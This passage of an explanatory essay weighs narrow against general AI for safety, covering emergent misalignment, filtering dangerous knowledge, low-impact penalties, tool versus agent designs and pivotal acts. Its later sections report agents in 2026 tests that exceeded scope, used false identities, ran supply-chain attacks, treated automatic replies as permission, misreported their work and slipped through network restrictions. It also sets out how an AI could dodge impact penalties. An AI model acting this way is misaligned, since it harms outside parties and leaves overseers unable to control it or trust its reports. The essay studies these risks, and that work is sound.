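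Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and suggests that models below a certain size don't reliably develop it. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites studies that found it in models of many sizes, even when fine-tuning changed very little of the network. Some of this disagreement may come from measurement. The second paper also cites evidence that the rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

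Stopping training early may largely solve the problem. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the models learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping sooner usually avoided the misalignment while keeping more than 90 percent of the performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, however, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules and found none that taught the narrow task just as well while leaving the model clearly better behaved elsewhere. Both results could be right if avoiding misalignment means losing a little performance, which a company might or might not accept.

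Nobody has settled why the effects of such narrow training spread so far. One explanation is that a general model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and that bad examples strengthen an unpleasant one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation by identifying a pattern of activity inside the network that seems to correspond to such a character. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 28 percent to none in 2,100 tries, and adding it to an untouched model produced misaligned answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that they could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions it would later answer badly.

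Other researchers think the model infers the intention behind the examples, which would explain why the security class made a difference. The two explanations are compatible, since a harmful intention is good evidence of what a character is like.

All these experiments used bad training examples, so the risk is lower for a company with good data. But large datasets contain mistakes, and a company that tested only the code its model writes would not notice if the model also started giving worse medical advice. A general model is still general after fine-tuning, although fine-tuning changes what it does best.

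### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

People who mainly worry about one subject, such as biological weapons, may not need a true specialist, because they could train a general model on everything else. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering texts related to biological threats out of the training data. The filtered models did no better than random guessing on some tests of this knowledge, and they lost little general ability. A good deal of later training on the missing subject did not restore the knowledge. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user pasted into a question, so a filtered model with a search engine might be able to look up what it lacks.

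Filtering depends on identifying the texts to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that filtering can be expensive, makes mistakes and may reduce the quality of the data. It seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower kinds of behaviour, which makes sense because a virology textbook is easy to recognise, while examples of deception are scattered through novels, news reports and history books. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, so it studies removing individual tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeping the rest.

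The alternative is **unlearning**, or training a finished model to lose knowledge, but it has a poor record. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* says it is extremely hard to remove a capability once a model has learned it, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites evidence that filtering holds up better than unlearning when someone later tries to train the knowledge back in.

Distillation may still make unlearning work. Researchers have found that a new model trained to copy an unlearned one can do as well as a model that saw only harmless data. Unlearning probably hides much of the knowledge without erasing it, and the new model may never learn the hidden part because it copies only the old model's outputs.

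*Beyond Data Filtering* improves on another method, which trains a network to keep dangerous knowledge in a known part, so that developers can delete that part afterwards. Developers therefore avoid the difficulty that Michaud and colleagues had, of separating skills after training. In an experiment the paper cites, the method still worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples, whereas filtering failed. Once part of the network has started to specialise in a subject, the network tends to store what it learns from unlabelled examples of that subject there too.

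A general model that knows no virology is still a generalist, and it may be good at hacking or persuasion. But its knowledge gap is deliberately narrow. If a few subjects account for most of the danger, leaving them out of a general model could provide much of the safety people want from narrow AI while keeping most of the benefits of breadth. Medicine would be a difficult case, because doctors and vaccine developers need some of the same virology as a weapon maker.

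### Training specialists on a generalist's data

Bengio and colleagues accept that someone may have to build a generalist, but want one that does not pursue goals. Their design, Scientist AI, would work out possible explanations for what people have observed, then estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. It could also write artificial training data about a single field, which engineers could use to train a specialist.

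A specialist in a carefully chosen field, such as battery design, might be far better than any human at that work yet know nothing about persuasion or hacking. Bengio and colleagues think this ignorance would give strong assurance that the specialist could not escape human control by itself.

Artificial data can already train specialists in subjects that people understand well enough to simulate. The random forests that choose a method for deflecting an asteroid learned entirely from simulated asteroids. A generalist might generate training data for fields that have no simulator, but the specialist would then learn the generalist's mistakes.

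A specialist trained on a generalist's output might also inherit traits that the data never mentions. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those lists, showed a stronger preference for owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so a specialist trained from scratch would probably avoid it. Even so, the experiment shows that checking artificial data for forbidden subjects may not reveal everything a model will learn from it.

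The proposal is also untested. Bengio and colleagues describe it in a few sentences and report no experiment testing it, and nobody has built a full Scientist AI. They acknowledge that a user could turn one into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. The generalist's owner would therefore have to guard it closely, even if the specialists were harmless.

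Even specialists might be harmful if they had goals of their own. Several narrow agents with complementary skills could work together against people, and a narrow agent might find a way to make a more capable version of itself. The researchers therefore think the safest AI is one that isn't an agent.

### Whether intelligence is one skill or many

Goldfeder and colleagues, who favour specialised AI, would expect specialists to eventually outperform generalists. Computing power and network capacity are always limited, so a system that devotes all its resources to one task should beat one that divides them. Training a network on several tasks at once can also make it worse at each of them if the tasks require conflicting changes to its weights. They doubt that one AI could both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry as well as two specialists could.

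They also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no learning method is best for every possible problem. This is weak support because the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including those whose data contain no pattern. The problems people care about have a lot in common, such as the laws of physics and the rules of logic, so one method could be good at nearly all of them.

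The usual objection to specialisation is the "bitter lesson", which the computer scientist Rich Sutton drew in 2019 from the history of AI. General methods that used more computing power had repeatedly overtaken programs into which researchers had built their own knowledge of chess, speech or vision. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton but think his lesson is about a different question. As computers improve, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein predictor, but the predictor will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

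They are right that the lesson doesn't rule out specialists. AlphaZero learned chess without any human strategy, and it was still a specialist in board games. But they haven't shown that a specialist should learn only from its own field. Experiments have to settle whether learning other subjects helps or hinders, and the answer seems to differ between proteins and mathematics.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that many large models are already specialised inside. These models send each piece of text to a few of their many parts, known as "experts". But the name is misleading. When the French company Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious pattern in which experts handled which topics. Engineers therefore couldn't extract a biology specialist from such a model and use it separately.

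Michaud and colleagues end with the underlying disagreement, which is about how general models work. A general model may be a huge collection of separate skills, each with its own mechanisms. If so, engineers should in principle be able to move only the mechanisms for coding into a small model. Alternatively, the model's intelligence may come from a single algorithm that it applies to everything. A strong specialist would then need the same algorithm, which would make it a general intelligence with knowledge of only one subject.

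The evidence fits neither view perfectly. Kimina got better at formal proofs while getting worse at ordinary mathematics, which suggests that even closely related skills are partly separate. A model's character seems harder to separate into parts, since training on a few thousand examples of bad code can change its answers about almost anything, an effect called emergent misalignment.

AlphaFold and the learned weather models show that engineers can build a strong specialist without a generalist when a field has plenty of data in a fixed form. For work that people describe in ordinary language, the strong specialists so far seem to have started as general models. A company that wants an AI accountant will therefore probably start with a general model and try to restrict it to accounting.

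## Keeping a capable system to a limited task

An owner can restrict a general model to accounting by giving it a goal that penalises side effects, allowing it only to advise people, or instructing it to work only on the accounts. Instructing it is by far the easiest method, but in tests in 2026 the most capable agents sometimes went beyond their instructions. The other two methods also have problems.

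### Penalising side effects

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an example much like the agent told to minimise storm damage. An extremely powerful AI whose only goal was to keep spam out of one account could achieve this by shutting down the internet. Instead of listing everything the AI must not do, they suggest penalising it for changing the world much at all:

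U = u − μR

The AI tries to maximize U = u − μR, where u measures how well it does its task, R measures how much it changes the world, and μ sets how heavily those changes count against it. There is a limit on u but none on R, so no success is ever great enough to justify an enormous side effect.

To measure R, the AI compares the world as it expects it to be with a world in which nobody ever managed to switch it on. That second world has to be possible, so the designers might send the "on" signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. One version of the penalty is

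R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

V is one possible set of results for billions of unrelated measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any such set. The measurements don't need to be important themselves, because the hope is that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing at least some of them.

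Unpredictability makes this problem easier, because accidental effects mostly don't count. If an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, the choice of fruit might swing a very close election, but the AI couldn't have known which way, so the probability of each result hardly changes.

Choosing μ is much harder. If μ is very high, the AI does nothing, so the designers could start there and lower it until the AI does something useful. Suppose u is the percentage of spam removed. A careful filter removes 60 percent and has an R of 1, while shutting down the internet removes 100 percent and has an R of 1,000. The AI then chooses the careful filter for any μ between about 0.04 and 60, which gives the designers plenty of room for error.

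But suppose R measures impact badly. The careful filter gets an R of 10 because people notice it and write about it, while the shutdown gets only 12 because the AI has found a way to do it that most of the measurements miss. With μ at 9, doing nothing scores best. With μ at 8, the careful filter scores 60 − 80 = −20 and the shutdown scores 100 − 96 = 4. Lowering μ takes the AI straight from doing nothing to shutting down the internet, and no value of μ would make it choose the careful filter.

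Armstrong and Levinstein warn about this kind of jump. Designers might lower μ a million times without effect, then skip past the safe range and into the dangerous one on the next step. There may be no safe range at all, because any visible action by such an AI could become news and affect economic policy or later AI research. The AI might then have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

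A limit on how much an AI changes the world can exempt the result that people want. Suppose an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and its owners announce a year later whether that stock beat all the others. A random pick would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. The AI has to keep the world close to one in which a random pick won, so in theory it can make a winning pick likely without changing much else. A simpler version exempts whatever message the AI sends, but then nothing in the goal prevents the message from doing harm.

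### Two AIs and an asteroid

The penalty could also stop an AI from doing something very good. If an asteroid were heading for the Earth, a low-impact AI would not aim a laser to deflect it, because saving the Earth is a very large change. (Real plans for deflection use spacecraft, but this example is about goals.)

Armstrong and Levinstein's solution is to divide the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice supplies the horizontal coordinate for the laser and Bob supplies the vertical one. It works like this:

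1. Alice's goal counts only the possible worlds in which Bob is off.
2. In those worlds nobody supplies the correct vertical coordinate, so the laser misses.
3. Supplying the correct horizontal coordinate therefore has almost no impact there. Alice's goal rewards a correct answer, so Alice gives one.
4. Bob supplies the vertical coordinate for the same reason.
5. In fact both AIs are on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

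Even if Alice is almost certain that Bob is on, nothing that happens in worlds where Bob is on affects Alice's score. The penalty still discourages Alice from escaping and taking control of other computers, because that would have a large impact even with Bob off.

However, the same method could also let the two AIs jointly cause an accident. If the correctly aimed laser destroyed a satellite before reaching the asteroid, neither AI's goal would penalise this, because the laser would have pointed somewhere else if either AI had been off. People would still have to check the combined effect of the two answers.

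The scheme also fails if the AIs can observe each other. Suppose Alice and Bob are robots, and Alice's camera shows Bob at work. Alice's goal still counts only worlds in which Bob is off, so Alice has to explain the picture some other way, perhaps as a faulty camera or an elaborate trick. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined, and see no reason to think they would still aim the laser safely. The scheme might suit two sealed programs that each return one number, but not two agents that can browse the same internet.

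Armstrong and Levinstein considered letting Alice learn a general idea of "low impact" from the worlds in which Bob is off, then apply it when Bob is on. But the rule "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on" also counts as low-impact in every world Alice learned from. People can see that this rule is absurd, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to define what is wrong with it.

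### Loopholes in later penalties

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review the later work and find that every obvious choice of comparison has a flaw:

- If the AI compares the world with how it was when the AI started, it has a reason to reverse changes that other people make.
- If it compares the world with one in which it never acted, it has a reason to undo its own work. An AI that had cured a patient might score better by making the patient ill again.
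- If it compares each action with doing nothing from now on, the comparison may itself be a disaster. A self-driving car that stops steering halfway round a bend will crash, so a crash counts as normal.

Researchers also tried new definitions of impact. **Relative reachability** penalises an AI for making situations impossible to reach, so it gets a larger penalty for smashing a vase than for moving it. **Attainable utility** starts with a set of unrelated goals and penalises any change in how well the AI could achieve them, including improvements. This should discourage the AI from gathering money or computers, because these would help with almost any goal.

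An AI can get around that second penalty by building another AI that has no such restriction. The new AI gains the power, while the first AI's abilities hardly change. Persuading a person to act on its behalf could work the same way. Armstrong and Levinstein's measurements of the world don't have this loophole, because they register a change no matter who makes it.

But a purely physical measure can badly misrank impacts. Suppose an AI's work shifts the Earth very slightly, and over a billion years this noticeably alters the orbits of the planets. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be a tiny change in comparison. So R has to reflect what people care about, which the approach was supposed to avoid specifying. Specifying R may still be easier than teaching an AI all human values. As Naiff and Goel point out, people who completely disagree about whether an invasion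 is good can agree that it is a big change.

Researchers usually define these penalties for small artificial worlds with known rules. A real agent would have to estimate its impact from an imperfect model of the world, and it could lower its penalty by making that model less accurate. Naiff and Goel consider how to choose μ an open problem even with a perfect measure of impact. Making an AI narrow by objective is a promising research idea, but companies can't yet rely on it.

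### Tools and agents

Another approach is to let the AI work out what to do and leave people to do it. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised AI safety researchers for neglecting this option. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his example of Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the best one. The driver can ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car.

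Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always have a system calculate the best action without carrying it out. He expected even AGI to work like this by default. He thought such a system would be far safer than an agent because a program that only calculates and displays answers has no reason to trick anyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, partly because people often can't check an AI's advice. Deep Blue could recommend moving a pawn, but its full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible moves. If an AI claims that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence.

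Programmers could require the AI to explain its advice, but then they would need a way to score explanations. If the score depends on how well things turn out, a false explanation may score best because it gets the user to do what the program rates highly. If the score depends on whether the user's beliefs are accurate, the AI may choose advice that is easy to predict instead of advice that helps. Yudkowsky concluded that the phrase "just make suggestions" does not specify a design.

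He was right that a tool can mislead its users, but they can check an answer without following the reasoning behind it. Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, used experiments to test AlphaFold's prediction about fertilisation. Tool AI is safest where such tests are quick and easy and a wrong answer does little harm before somebody runs them. Advice on how to run a country over the next 20 years is slow and difficult to test, and bad advice can do a lot of harm in the meantime.

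Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally takes the form of advice. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and a trading program places its orders within microseconds. People mainly notice the small part of software that interacts with them.

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people to turn tools into agents. One reason is that people want a task done, not just advice on how to do it. Another is that people slow the system down. If a person's checks account for half the time a trading system takes to decide, then by Amdahl's law even infinitely fast software would only double its speed. A rival firm that removed the person could go much faster.

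Human checks may even stop helping. In "advanced chess", people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicking the wrong move, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because acting helps them learn. A system that can choose its next experiment will usually learn more from 100 experiments than one that receives 100 results chosen in advance. Gwern then offers a short proof that an agent can match any tool. If acting would not help, the agent can simply give an answer.

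The proof holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, which Gwern acknowledges requires enough data. It also considers ability but not risk. An agent that is slightly better on average but occasionally breaks into someone else's computer might not be worth using.

Karnofsky was right that a system could become very capable without any built-in goal to pursue in the world, since early chatbots only answered questions. That stopped being the default when companies connected the same models to programs that carry out their output. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to do more complex tasks with less human help. Gwern's economic prediction seems to hold for such work. It seems weaker in medicine and planetary defence, where a person's decision takes little time compared with the rest of the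 process and a mistake could be terrible. In the MASAI trial, for example, radiologists still decided which women to call back.

### Services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that very advanced AI could be a large collection of systems, called **comprehensive AI services**, instead of a single agent. Each system performs some task, such as translating, designing a bridge or checking another system's design. One service is developing new services, so the collection could handle any task that people bring to it without any single part having to pursue broad goals of its own. The collection would also produce agents.

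Drexler argues that an AGI agent would offer "no compelling value" beyond what separate services can provide. People who want a bridge need a good design service, and the bridge would be no better if the same system also translated texts and prepared tax returns. Separate services can compete and be used to check each other's work for flaws. A service can also draw on broad knowledge while doing a narrow task. For example, knowledge of medicine, law and cooking improves a translation system, but its only task is still to translate text.

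He also expects engineers to narrow a service's focus as they improve it, because abilities that the task doesn't need cost money to run. So far, costs have often favoured general models instead. Training one is expensive, but the company that owns it can sell it for thousands of different jobs. Businesses do buy separate services for writing code, answering customers and summarising documents, much as Drexler predicted, but often the same general model is behind all of them.

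General agents have also arrived without anyone first showing that they offer compelling value. This suggests that companies won't choose services just because they are safer, though it doesn't refute Drexler's claim that people could get the same benefits from services. Drexler says that his approach reduces the problem of controlling AGI agents but doesn't solve it.

### Frozen weights and long plans

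A more specific proposal is to prevent an AI from learning after its developers release it. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry in an essay competition on the future of AI, argues that this would rule out a takeover. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before deploying it, so it can't form new memories. According to the essay, a frozen model can't carry out a multi-stage plan because it has no memory of which stages it has finished.

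AI agents in 2026 can work through a task in stages without any change to the model's weights. The program that runs an agent records the task, the actions so far and their results, and gives this record to the model before every new step. The model can then see that it has finished stage two and start stage three. If the record gets too long, the agent can write notes in a file and read them later. A person who couldn't form new memories could follow a long recipe in a similar way, by ticking off each step.

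In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, AI agents worked by themselves on a multi-step cybersecurity challenge. One agent used several false identities and edited its earlier messages after someone publicly objected to them, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. Agents also found and used account details that another agent had left online in an earlier run. Information can therefore survive between runs even if the owner deletes an agent's own records.

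An AI with frozen weights can't permanently acquire a skill by practising, and it loses track of its work if someone removes all its records. But an owner who relied on these limits would have to control every place where the AI could leave a note for itself or another agent, including public websites.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

AISI ran that July challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could fetch tools. To measure what the models could do, it also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, or about 8 percent, an agent took actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Business Standard reports 19 such actions in total, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

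In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a real, publicly used software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the activity within about an hour. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told The Indian Express that the models took "deliberate, deceptive actions they had not been asked to take" while attempting a task they had been given.

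The 8 percent rate in this test does not mean that 8 percent of all agents misbehave. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three, about one in 47,000, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's agents reached the internet only through a mistake in the setup, whereas AISI's agents had access from the start.

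AISI then tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would behave similarly, again with the safeguards off (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). This time, other language models simulated the whole environment, so no action could affect anything real. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. Astra completed such an attack on a target outside the test in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

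Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet after AISI clarified that only the listed, local parts of the environment were within the test. The 29.2 percent apparently comes from the original wording, so vague instructions may explain part of it, but they can't explain the attacks that continued after the clarification.

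Astra often asked permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking permission is a good safeguard only if somebody reads the request and can refuse it. A company that runs thousands of agents overnight may have nobody available to do this.

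AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and, because of them, done something it would not do in a real setting. But the real incidents in July make it hard to dismiss the result for that reason, and AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

These were also hacking tests, in which the agents' task was to break into something. An accounting agent has less reason to attack anyone, but it might still go beyond its task, for example by using a password it finds in an email because it can't otherwise finish the monthly accounts.

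OpenAI found this sort of problem in its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved it. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to Rai, it also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. An owner who checks an agent's work by reading its reports would have trouble detecting that it had exceeded its scope or authorisation if those reports were inaccurate.

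Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before finishing a task. But it also continued without asking and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within scope. Choosing μ involves a similar balance, since an agent is dangerous if it never stops at an obstacle but useless if it always does. The report also gives some support to Gwern's argument, because customers pay for finished tasks, and developers may train away some of an agent's caution to provide them.

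In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI gave a pre-release version its hardest cyber test, which the model solved in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI had expected the test to remain useful for months. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the target was a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review and had no planted weaknesses. OpenAI says the public version has stricter safeguards. The test measured whether the model could break in when asked, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem of keeping its models within scope. But a more skilled agent can do more damage when it goes beyond its task.

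Owners can add barriers that don't depend on the agent following instructions, such as blocking its internet connection, limiting which passwords it has and using another program to monitor it. Suppose an agent tries to exceed its scope in 1 percent of tasks and the barriers stop 99 percent of those attempts. The agent would then exceed its scope in one task in 10,000. That might be acceptable for a small firm, but a service that handled a million tasks a day would have about 100 such failures daily.

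The real number could be worse, because a capable agent may look for gaps in its restrictions. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and OpenAI paused much of the work on its most capable models. AISI warns that barriers and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at evading them. The surest restriction is still to withhold access to anything the agent doesn't need. An accounting agent that can read invoices and propose payments but cannot make them is much safer than one that has the bank password and has been firmly told to be careful.

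### When narrow services add up

Even if each system stays within its task, a group can do things that no one intended. Armstrong and Levinstein raise this problem for their own proposal, since many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI's goal indifferent to the other AIs, but they describe this as a patch for one problem and don't claim that there are no others.

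A navigation program gives each driver the fastest route, but if it sends thousands of drivers down the same side street, everyone may end up going slower. Gwern uses this example to argue that a popular tool already acts on the world through the people who follow its advice.

A company could also build a general agent by accident. Suppose it has separate programs that read email, search the web, write code, schedule work and make payments. To save time, an employee sends the output of each program to the next. Another employee adds a planner that chooses which program to run, and a third adds a shared file that gives the planner a record of what has already happened. A manager then tells the planner to keep running until late deliveries fall by 20 percent. The company now has a system that observes, plans, acts, checks the result and tries again. It can do a wide range of things to reach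 a goal, although each employee made only a small improvement.

Testing each program separately would not show how this system behaves. With 20 programs, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to run three different ones in a row, and many more if the planner can repeat them. If a web search returns harmful instructions, they do no harm when a person reads the page, but they may when the next program in the chain follows them.

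Drexler thinks a structured system of services has advantages over one large agent, because people can inspect what passes between the parts and limit what each part receives. But he also says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in such systems need more study. In AISI's July tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Those were general agents, so the tests are weak evidence of how simpler services would behave, but they show that separate systems can coordinate through channels their owners never meant them to share.

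### Misuse of narrow tools

A narrow system that stays narrow can still be dangerous if misused. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert who wanted to develop a new biological weapon would not need AGI, only a model that was very good at biology. Software that is good at finding weaknesses in computer systems can help attackers break in as well as help defenders make repairs. Similarly, the owner of an asteroid-deflection system could use it to push an asteroid towards the Earth.

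Transformer also mentions lost translation jobs and the excessive flattery of GPT-4o, which may have played a role in several suicides. These are weaker examples, because GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, and so are most recent translation systems. They show that an AI can do harm without being an AGI, but not that a narrow AI would have done the same harm. The biological and cyber examples are better evidence, since people could build specialised tools for either purpose.

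The bottlenecks that slow cures may also slow weapons. Turning a design for a harmful organism into the real thing takes materials, skill and a laboratory, and many attempts would probably fail. But attackers don't need regulators' approval or evidence from large trials, and one success may be enough, so these delays may not protect the public as much as they hold back medicine. Software has fewer physical bottlenecks, so a specialised hacking tool could cause widespread damage much sooner.

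Narrow tools have one disadvantage compared with general models. A general model can often recognise and refuse a suspicious request, although people sometimes get around this. A protein-design program that handles only proteins can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a poisoner, because nothing in its input describes what the user plans to do. Its operators would have to check who is using it, limit its most dangerous functions or keep it off the open internet. They can no longer do any of this once they have published the whole program for anyone to download.

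## Whether a limited AI could prevent a catastrophe

Even if every owner of a narrow system keeps it under control, somebody else may build a dangerous general AI. A narrow system could reduce that risk only by helping to stop the other AI or limit the damage. Limited software already helps protect the Earth from asteroids, but a dangerous general AI is much harder to defend against.

### Arbital's open problem

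Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* describes the unsolved problem of finding an AI that is restricted enough to be much safer than an ordinary agent but can still do something useful enough to prevent a catastrophe. Each requirement is easy to meet alone, since a pocket calculator is safe and an AI that could take over every data centre on Earth could stop its rivals.

Arbital's example is a "Provability Oracle", an AI that does nothing except prove theorems:

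1. People give the AI a mathematical statement.
2. The AI looks for a proof, written in a formal language that software can check.
3. A simple program, whose exact code the AI doesn't know, checks the proof.
4. The program shows people a 1 if the proof is valid and a 0 if it isn't, then deletes the proof.

The AI also runs inside a shielded box, so people get only a 0 or a 1 from it per question. Even 1,000 answers would hold no more information than about 125 characters of text, which leaves little room for manipulation. Unless the AI can hack the checking program, it can't get a 1 for a false proof. It could still withhold a valid proof, so people couldn't conclude from a 0 that no proof exists.

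The best oracle might be a very capable general model that can affect the world only through that one digit, rather than a model built to be narrow.

Nobody has explained how knowing which theorems are provable could save the world. People could agree to build only Provability Oracles, but according to Arbital, humanity probably can't coordinate well enough to stick to one kind of AI indefinitely. The oracle would do nothing to stop someone who broke the agreement.

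Arbital asks for a task that would make great progress on this larger problem and that also has at least one of these features:

- **The goal is exceptionally easy to specify.** "The asteroid misses the Earth" is this kind of goal, while "nobody builds a dangerous AI" is not. The designers would still need a reliable way to limit side effects.
- **A known algorithm can do the task without improving itself.** The designers then don't have to worry about whether the AI will keep its goals when it rewrites its own code.
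- **The AI has very few options.** People could then foresee everything it might do, but one of those options would have to be a valuable solution that they could not have found themselves.

The Provability Oracle comes close to having the last of these features, but it lacks a theorem worth proving.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on narrow plans

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the search will probably fail. They explain why in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to their book. Their argument has three premises:

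1. Some plans sound narrow but require general abilities, which are dangerous.
2. Plans that really are narrow would not stop anyone else from building dangerous AI.
3. Nobody has found a plan that is both narrow and effective.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of a plan that only sounds narrow. Senior people in the AI industry suggested using a very persuasive AI to convince politicians to ban dangerous AI development. The AI would only need to talk, but to change a reluctant leader's mind, it would have to predict many possible reactions and find the few remarks that lead to the right one. It could use the same abilities to deceive its operators. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to training an AI to drive red cars and then being surprised that it can drive blue ones.

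Another objection to using AI to persuade politicians to adopt a ban is that if good arguments are enough, people can present them now, and if they are not, the plan needs a dangerous degree of persuasive power. This is a convincing objection to an AI that can persuade anyone of anything, but it overlooks more modest help. Software that checks a minister's briefing for errors, for example, might make honest arguments more effective without manipulating anybody, though it would not guarantee a ban.

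Some plans call for AI to invent a technology that stops dangerous AI from spreading, but people could not reliably tell whether the AI's blueprints were safe to build. A radically new technology might do its damage during the first test.

The claim that truly narrow plans don't stop anyone is mostly right about the Provability Oracle. People can't ask it to prove "I am safe to use", because that isn't a mathematical statement. Yudkowsky and Soares think that anyone who could define safety precisely enough for a proof would understand intelligence well enough to probably be able to design a safe AI directly.

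But some useful properties are much easier to define. Aguirre points out that programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and hopes that AI provers will extend this to much longer ones. One such property might be that a person can always shut the program down. He also wants a national effort to rewrite existing software so that it is provably secure. A 1 from the oracle would confirm that a program met its specification. Secure software would make it harder for thieves to steal a powerful model, and harder for an AI to break out of its owner's network. It would not stop a company from deliberately building a dangerous AI, and attackers could still trick an employee into giving them a password. The oracle would be more useful than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, but still far from enough.

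The remaining premise, that nobody has found a suitable plan, is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose the probability that such a plan exists was 50 percent before anyone looked. If the search had a 90 percent chance of finding an existing plan, its failure lowers that probability to about 9 percent. If the search had only a 30 percent chance, the probability is still about 41 percent. Few people have spent years on this problem, so the 30 percent figure is probably closer to the truth.

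A more direct reason for Yudkowsky's pessimism is his claim that "There are no pivotal weak acts," quoted in Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). A **pivotal act** is a single action that makes the world much safer, such as stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky argues that such an act takes so much power that no AI capable of it could be safe merely because it was weak. An AI that could get past every rival company's defences could presumably get past its owner's too.

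Extraordinary skill in one field might not be enough either. Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act is destroying all the specialised chips that AI runs on. According to a commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, an earlier post by Critch, somebody would also have to stop people from making new chips and keep society from collapsing, which could mean persuading governments or replacing them. An AI that could only design tiny machines, however brilliantly, would not manage that.

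This is a strong argument against expecting one narrow AI to end the danger by itself. Planetary defence doesn't refute it, because an asteroid doesn't respond to the defence. Suppose a disaster could happen in ten equally likely ways, and narrow tools block nine of them. The risk falls by 90 percent if the threat is natural, but it may hardly fall if the threat is an intelligent opponent who can look for the remaining way.

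### Many modest tools

A limited AI can be worth building without being decisive. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), researchers at Forethought, argue that several kinds of AI application could each help with threats to humanity's survival:

- **Tools for understanding what is happening.** AI forecasts could warn people about a dangerous technology before it arrives, and automated fact-checking could help them decide whom to trust.
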